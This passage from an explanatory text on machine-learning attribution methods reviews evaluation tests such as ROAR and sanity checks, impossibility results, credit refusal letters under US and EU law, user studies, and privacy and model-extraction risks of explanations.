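3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with other shares and other attribution methods.

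The new model was trained on images with pixels removed, so a fall in accuracy suggests that those pixels contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and share of pixels removed, because accuracy varies between training runs. They also tested the procedure on artificial data, using a ranking that put the informative inputs last. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the removals reached the informative ones.

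The 2021 study applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the researchers removed pixels in the order given by guided backpropagation (a modified gradient), integrated gradients or a Shapley-based method, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell earlier when they used the orders given by four other methods.

That result does not show that the first three methods misdescribed the original model. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it tests how well a method finds the key features of the data set. Suppose a lender's file records both monthly and yearly income, and its model uses only yearly income. A correct explanation ranks yearly income first. If we remove yearly income and retrain, the new model can use monthly income and remain just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues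 acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed.

Redundancy also seems to give blurred maps better scores. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a retrained network can often fill in scattered gaps but can't recover a whole missing patch. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. Blurrier maps consistently did better on three image data sets, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant of the test. Smoothing had a similar effect in the CIFAR-10 study, where it brought the results of the study's own method level with those of two competitors that produced smoother maps. A better ROAR score alone is therefore not evidence of a more faithful explanation.

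### Randomising the model

A test can also change the model and keep the input the same. An explanation that describes what a network has learned should change when we destroy that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for digits and clothing. In a separate series, they randomised only one layer at a time. The gradient maps changed, as did those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient backwards, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They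 resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

After randomisation, viewers could still make out the bird in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar to the original. But when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visual similarity to multiplication by the input. As in the blackbird example, black pixels get a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a white digit on a black background survives.

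In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. But guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and integrated gradients still showed its shape, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken either map for a legitimate explanation.

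A method can pass these tests without explaining anything. For example, one that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a new map after every change. A failure is more informative, but it can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method on these tasks. In ordinary photographs, a useful map and the output of an edge detector may both highlight the main object, which makes them hard to tell apart.

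Researchers still use weight randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a low rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. *Playing the network backward* compares the backward calculations instead of the finished maps. Its measure separates trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps look alike, so part of the maps' apparent insensitivity to randomisation comes from condensing a long calculation into one picture.

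The converse test changes something that should not affect the explanation. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers that gave the same outputs for the same images, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both gave different maps for the two classifiers, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave the same map for both classifiers.

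### Gradients that highlight an empty block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah et al., 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a data set where the location of the evidence is known. Each image contains an informative block and an uninformative one, with the informative block at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. If large slopes mark the inputs that distinguish the classes, the gradient should highlight only the informative block. In networks trained in the usual way, it also highlighted the uninformative block.

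They call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image shows where the evidence lies in other images. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. They also compared these standard networks with robust ones, which are trained to resist small changes to the input, and extended the investigation to four image data sets with DiffROAR, a test related to ROAR.

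A linear model is the simplest example of leakage. Its slopes are the same for every image, so if it uses both positions, its saliency map highlights both blocks every time. The slopes are correct, since adding part of a digit to the empty block would change the score, but they don't show where the evidence in a particular image is. BlockMNIST is therefore strong evidence against using a saliency map to locate the evidence, but not against using the gradient to measure sensitivity.

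### Raw scores that the predictions do not determine

For classifiers with several classes, the gradient also depends on whether we explain a raw score or a probability. A network usually computes a raw score zᵢ(x) for each class and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Srinivas and Fleuret showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that raw-score gradients can be changed at will without affecting any prediction. Add the same function g(x) to every raw score. The new probability of class i is

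exp(zᵢ + g) / Σ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / [exp(g) Σ exp(zⱼ)] = pᵢ.

The probabilities are the same for every input, but the gradient of the raw score is now ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, adding it can change the gradient arbitrarily. For instance, g = −zᵢ makes the gradient of class i's raw score zero everywhere.

Suppose a model has raw scores of 2a + b for one class and a for another. The gradient of the first score is (2, 1), so a appears to matter twice as much as b. Subtracting 3a from both scores changes this gradient to (−1, 1), so a appears to count against the first class. But the difference between the scores is a + b in both versions, so the probability of the first class rises equally with a and b.

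Gradients of the probability itself, as Baehrens and colleagues defined them, do not have this ambiguity. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∇pᵢ = pᵢ × (∇zᵢ − Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ).

If we add ∇g to every raw gradient, the first term changes by ∇g. The sum also changes by ∇g, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the two changes cancel. ∇g also cancels when we explain the difference between two raw scores, as in the comparison of sports cars with convertibles.

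Simonyan and colleagues computed their saliency maps from raw scores to isolate one class from the others, but a single raw score cannot do this because the predictions depend only on the differences between raw scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a standard photograph classifier altered so that its probabilities stayed the same, but the maps computed from its raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of every picture. The maps computed from probabilities did not change. More generally, people can build models that make normal predictions and yield misleading explanations.

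Raw scores can still be useful in an unaltered network. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining raw scores improved localisation for both gradient methods and methods that integrate gradients, while GradCAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities. Raw scores also do not level off when the model is confident. The log-odds of a class, log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)], share this property and avoid the ambiguity of raw scores because they depend only on the probability. For a single example, their gradient is ∇pᵢ / [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], so it ranks the input features in the same order as the probability gradient.

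### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP have a stronger mathematical justification than a plain slope, but it doesn't help with some of the questions people ask. Suppose that two lenders' models depend only on income. Both give an approval probability of 0.2 at a baseline income of $20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of $40,000. Around $40,000, the probability rises with income in the first model and falls in the second. Completeness forces the contribution of income to be 0.3 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from this number whether earning another $2,000 would help.

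*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this observation to every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not. Unary QII is not complete in general, but it gives the same answer as the complete methods when a model depends on only one input, so it can't distinguish the two lenders either.

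The theorem has two assumptions:

- The input in question can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with piecewise linear behaviour, made of straight segments, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

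Now choose two ways in which the score might respond to the input within the range, such as rising and falling. A user has to decide between them from the attribution alone, by any rule, including one that uses chance. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

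Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any number φ, some model behaves that way near the applicant and has attribution φ. Because completeness ties the attribution to the average score over the baseline, we can keep the model the same near the applicant and change it further away until the attribution equals φ. We can do this for one model that rises near the applicant and another that falls, so any rule based only on the attribution must treat them alike.

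The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. It doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, or that all explanations must conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that its impossibility result is more surprising because it applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

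Bilodeau and colleagues also considered average performance, using the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of a complete attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of these models if the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. This is true only under a further condition, such as a baseline that averages zero. With n = 2 and baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8, the signs differ in 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only baseline value, they differ in 2%, although the average of x² is 0.64 in both cases.

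The experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 predictions per network. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to predict whether raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to identify the inputs to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

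These questions concern small changes, which favours local methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small range, the gradient always distinguishes an input that affects the score from one that barely does. An applicant who asks why her score differs from a reference person's is asking a different question, and the theorem doesn't rule out answering it with a complete attribution.

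Anyone who can query the model can also answer the local questions directly. We can find out whether another $2,000 of income would help by adding it to the application and running the model once. Checking that an input has no effect anywhere in a range requires more queries and a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose the range is 0.05 wide and the score changes by at most 1 per unit of the input. If the score differs from its original value by 0.01 at any point in the range, it must differ from that value over at least a fifth of the range. Ten random queries then have at least an 89% chance of finding a difference.

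The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to it. The queries provide the evidence of how a model responds, though attributions may still help to choose which inputs to test.

### Disagreement between methods

Users often see these differences as conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of those interviewed had met such conflicts in their daily work. The researchers used the interviews to define measures of disagreement, then examined how often explanations disagree and how practitioners respond. They called for evaluation measures to help users recognise the reliable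 explanation.

Such measures can help only if the explanations are meant to compute the same quantity. The gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value gave three different results for the two-input example. All three were exact, so more computation would not make them agree.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This could make a model easier to explain, for example by making it closer to linear. But agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are right, because the methods may share a false assumption.

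Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a case of this kind in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and explained its predictions with three attribution methods. For a neural network probe, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but all three poorly matched the measured effects on the language model.

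To measure those effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of 116 features, one at a time, and recorded the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They then compared these changes with SHAP scores for a linear probe, averaged over many reviews. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26) and had no statistically significant correlation with their direction (−0.05).

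Averaging partly explains the missing direction. SHAP scores for a linear probe subtract each feature's average activity, so over many reviews the positive and negative differences nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains is largely random. The probe's weights alone correlated with direction at 0.41. SHAP scores for individual reviews also correlated somewhat with direction, at about 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.10 for the neural network.

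The comparison also involves two models, since the SHAP scores describe the probe and the interventions measured the language model. SHAP scores are exact for a linear probe, so a poor match may mean that the two models use the features differently. The study is therefore better evidence against using a probe's explanation to explain the language model than against using SHAP to describe the probe.

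In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 edits with known effects, either adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the only word that did. They checked whether the attributions ranked the features that had changed above those that hadn't. The attributions did so 79% of the time for additions and 52% for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting a word usually makes its features inactive, and an inactive feature that is also rare in other reviews gets a SHAP score close to zero, even though its absence changed the sentiment.

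## Giving explanations to people affected by decisions

An American lender with a complex model can use attributions to help choose the reasons in a refusal letter, so the attribution method and baseline affect what the applicant reads. The letter has to satisfy the law, and the applicant may also take it as advice. Even an attribution that describes the model exactly can be poorly suited to meeting the legal requirements or to advising the applicant.

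### From scores to a refusal letter

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit and for making some unfavourable changes to existing credit. According to the official commentary that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can therefore be enough to give "length of credit history" as a reason, without a figure for how much it mattered.

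The commentary doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that only adds up points, these differences are Shapley values if missing factor values are replaced with independent draws from the group used for the average. The examples don't show how to treat joint effects of several factors, which are absent from such a scorecard but usually present in a complex model.

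Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for complex models that Nair and colleagues proposed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it:

1. Group related inputs into factors that can serve as reasons. For example, several measures of credit history may form one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, with the reference profile as the fixed baseline.
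4. Put the factors with the highest scores in the letter.

Recording education twice in the adult data changed its share. That doesn't happen when the same fact is recorded twice within a factor, because each factor counts as a single player. But the reason given is vaguer, so an applicant who reads "credit history" doesn't know which entry to check.

The choice of reference can change the letter even for a linear model. Suppose the log-odds of default fall by 0.03 for each extra $1,000 of income, rise by 0.02 for each percentage point of available credit in use, and fall by 0.1 for each year of credit history. We can compare a refused applicant with someone who has a very strong application and with someone who only just passed:

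| Factor | Refused applicant | Strong reference | Just-passing reference | Score against strong reference | Score against just-passing reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $100,000 | $45,000 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Credit in use | 70% | 20% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Credit history | 4 years | 15 years | 6 years | 1.10 | 0.20 |

A letter with two reasons lists income and credit history in the first case, and credit use and credit history in the second. The first letter omits credit use, the factor that most separates this applicant from the people who passed.

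Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons for using a reference close to the approval boundary. The refusal letter has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, one of the official examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the letter is supposed to show people where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, including the nearest point on the boundary, but their illustration uses a profile in which every input has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile.

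Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the Shapley ranking is the right way to choose the reasons. It is if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference between applicant and reference, but the regulation doesn't define them that way. When two factors have a joint effect, dividing it between them can leave both out of the letter, as in the earlier case of a short credit history combined with heavy credit use. Ranking factors by the effect of replacing each one alone would fix that case but fail when either of two faults is enough to cause the penalty. A lender can at least check a draft letter by replacing all the named factors together and running the model again.

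The wording can also make a correct attribution misleading. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) concerns a mortgage applicant whose income was sufficient but might not continue. It advises the bank not to give "insufficient income" as the reason, because that would be inaccurate, and suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. Underwriters made that decision, but the same problem arises with a model. If a factor called "income" combines the amount with how long the applicant has earned it, the lender can't tell from a high score for the factor which of the two to give as the reason.

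### The withdrawn American guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, once had guidance on complex models. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately identify why they refused credit.

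The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), as part of a much larger withdrawal announced in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains, because it rests on the statute, the regulation and the official commentary. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not change these, and ABA Banking Journal was still applying the rule in July 2026.

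In a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the agency issued a replacement, "Circular 2026-03", on 5 May 2026. The content he describes closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number may be a mistake. The column alone is weak evidence that the agency has brought the guidance back.

Another change affects the use of attributions to detect discrimination. A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, and it no longer refers to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that unintentionally harms a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). If they do, an input's influence on the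 gap in approval rates between groups will matter less in credit cases. The influence of a protected characteristic on a single decision will still matter, because the rule still bans treating applicants differently based on such characteristics.

### What European law requires

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated credit checks in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation guarantees to people subject to automated decisions.

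The court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The court did not name a method, but it suggested that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different data about them would have led to a different result. A company can measure this influence by changing the data and running the model again. A table of Shapley scores does not provide this information, and many applicants would not find it intelligible.

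A company can't refuse an explanation merely by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify a method either. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system. It applies only where other EU law doesn't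 already provide such a right.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force a week earlier and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date appears to be unchanged. However, the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the postponement seems to extend to the rules that classify them. A lender could therefore argue that applicants can't use the right before December 2027.

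### Why a high score is not advice

Attributions can suggest which inputs a refused applicant should look at, but they don't show which inputs the applicant can change or how large a change is needed to reverse the refusal.

Suppose a lender uses the score f(a, b) = a × b² as a predicted risk and refuses everyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with a = b = 1 scores 1 and is refused. The slopes are 1 for a and 2 for b. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 1/3 and 2/3, and Shapley values with random replacements give 1/3 and 1/2. All three methods rank b first. To pass by changing only one input, the applicant has to lower a below 0.5 or b below about 0.71.

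If b records a past event, such as a missed payment, the applicant can only work on a. Even if both inputs can change, a may be the better choice. Suppose lowering a by 0.1 takes one month and lowering b by 0.1 takes six. The applicant can then pass in about five months by working on a, but would need about eighteen by working on b.

A small improvement in the top-ranked input may not change the decision. Lowering b by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.81, and the lender still refuses. If the slope stayed at 2, lowering b by a little over 0.25 would be enough, but at b = 0.75 the score is 0.56, which is still too high.

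The attributions also don't depend on the cutoff. If the lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.1 or more, the applicant has to lower a below 0.1 or b below 0.32, but the slopes, integrated gradients and Shapley values stay the same. Unary QII for the decision does depend on the cutoff, but it measures how often randomly replacing an input reverses the decision, not how much the applicant has to change it.

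Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons, but not advice. If an old missed payment was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can do nothing about it. Useful advice therefore needs a separate calculation, such as a search for the smallest feasible change that would reverse the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017 and called it counterfactual. In the two-input example, lowering each input by 0.21 would reverse the decision, if both can fall together.

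Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this advice relies on two assumptions that may not hold. A change in an input must correspond to a real action, and the model must stay the same until the person applies again. Real actions often change several inputs. For example, an applicant who closes a credit card to have fewer accounts also loses that card's limit, which may raise the share of available credit in use.

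### Do attributions improve people's decisions?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with professionals and volunteers who judge a model's predictions about someone or something else. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested gradient-based GradCAM heat maps. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

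Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with heat maps raised it by 4.4. The researchers also tested models with deliberate faults, such as a bias towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Faulty predictions lowered accuracy from the 73.0% baseline by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may therefore have reduced the harm by about two points, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

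An earlier experiment tested more directly whether people can detect faulty models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and three co-authors showed 54 people a dog-breed classifier's predictions with attribution maps from gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Some versions of the classifier were defective, for instance because the researchers had trained them on wrong labels. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each version for sale. They relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were correct and failed to identify the defective models from the maps.

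Showing people the slopes can even make errors harder to notice. In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 participants used a linear model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw the model's coefficients, which are its exact slopes, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of a model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

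Shapley explanations can make people follow a model more closely. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to prepare for an operation, before and after they saw a model's advice. They measured how far each answer moved towards the advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. This is good evidence that explanations are persuasive, but it doesn't show that the decisions improved, since moving towards the advice helps only when it is better than the clinician's first answer.

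The wider literature gives little reason to expect large benefits. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI systems performed together. It covered many kinds of explanation, so it can't rule out benefits from a particular method.

None of the four experiments described here tested people who had received a decision about themselves. A refused applicant knows things that an outsider does not, such as whether a listed debt is real, so even a short list of reasons could help them find an error. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers credit files with a planted error and letters explaining the refusal, each based on one of several attribution methods, and comparing how many volunteers find the error with each method.

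### Protecting the people in the data

A published QII score could also reveal information about other individuals, because it is an average over their records. Datta and colleagues limit this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results. At a privacy level of ε, changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε (about 2.7 at ε = 1), so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

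The noise depends on sensitivity, which is the most that a result can change when one record changes. Datta and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, for which

average size of the noise = sensitivity / ε.

The influence of an input on one person's outcome has sensitivity 1/n in a dataset of n records, because each record supplies only one of the n replacement values. The adult data contain 32,561 people, so the noise at ε = 1 has an average size of 0.00003. The noise for a Shapley score is at most twice as large, and both amounts are far too small to affect a report such as Mr X's.

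Influence on the gap between a group and everyone else needs more noise. Its sensitivity is 2 divided by the size of the smaller of the two groups, because one person has more effect on the approval rate of a small group. Datta and colleagues treated a result as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005, and they call the probability of this the loss in utility. At ε = 1, they calculated a loss of practically zero for women and men, 0.08 for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo, and 0.13 for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

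The published figures for the two small groups are lower than the paper's formula implies. For the group of 311, the sensitivity is 2/311, so the noise has an average size of 0.0064, which is above the limit, and would exceed the limit 46% of the time. For the group of 271, the share is 51%. For the 1,039 people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, it is about 7%, not the published 0.006%. The noise is negligible for large groups, but private reports on disparity are less reliable for small minorities than the published figures suggest.

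Protection also weakens as a lender publishes more results from the same records. Under the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a report with 13 scores at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 13. Thousands of such reports would leave almost no guaranteed protection, although more refined accounting gives lower totals. Running a calculation on a random tenth of the records, instead of all of them, reduces its ε from 1 to at most 0.2.

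The proof of these guarantees keeps the model fixed and changes one record in the comparison data, which supply the replacements. The guarantees therefore protect the people in the comparison data, but they do not cover what an explanation reveals about the people whose records the lender used to train the model.

Strobel's *Aspects of Transparency in Machine Learning* (2019) described work in progress on that second risk, reporting that some explanations leak information about the training data in certain situations. The full study, *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021), found that explanations computed by passing slopes backwards through a network, including plain gradients, can reveal a significant amount about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Explanations based on altered copies of the input leaked less.

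Gradients leak information about whether someone's record was in the training data because they reflect how the model behaves near its decision boundary. A confident prediction tends to have a small gradient, and models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. This information can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they had the disease.

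### Disclosing the model

Gradients can also reveal the model. A single gradient of a linear model contains all its weights, so a lender using such a model discloses them the first time it gives an exact gradient as an explanation. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt, 2018) proves that anyone who can obtain gradients at inputs of their choice can recover a neural network with one hidden layer of units that replace negative values with zero. The number of gradients needed grows with the number of hidden units but not with the number of input features.

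In experiments, reconstructing a model from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstructing it from predictions. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, and it assumes that whoever queries the model can choose the inputs freely, which an applicant with one refusal letter can't do. Strobel notes that the work also draws no conclusions about the privacy of the training data. The risk is greatest for a company that offers exact gradients through an online service. A letter that names a few factors reveals far less about the model.
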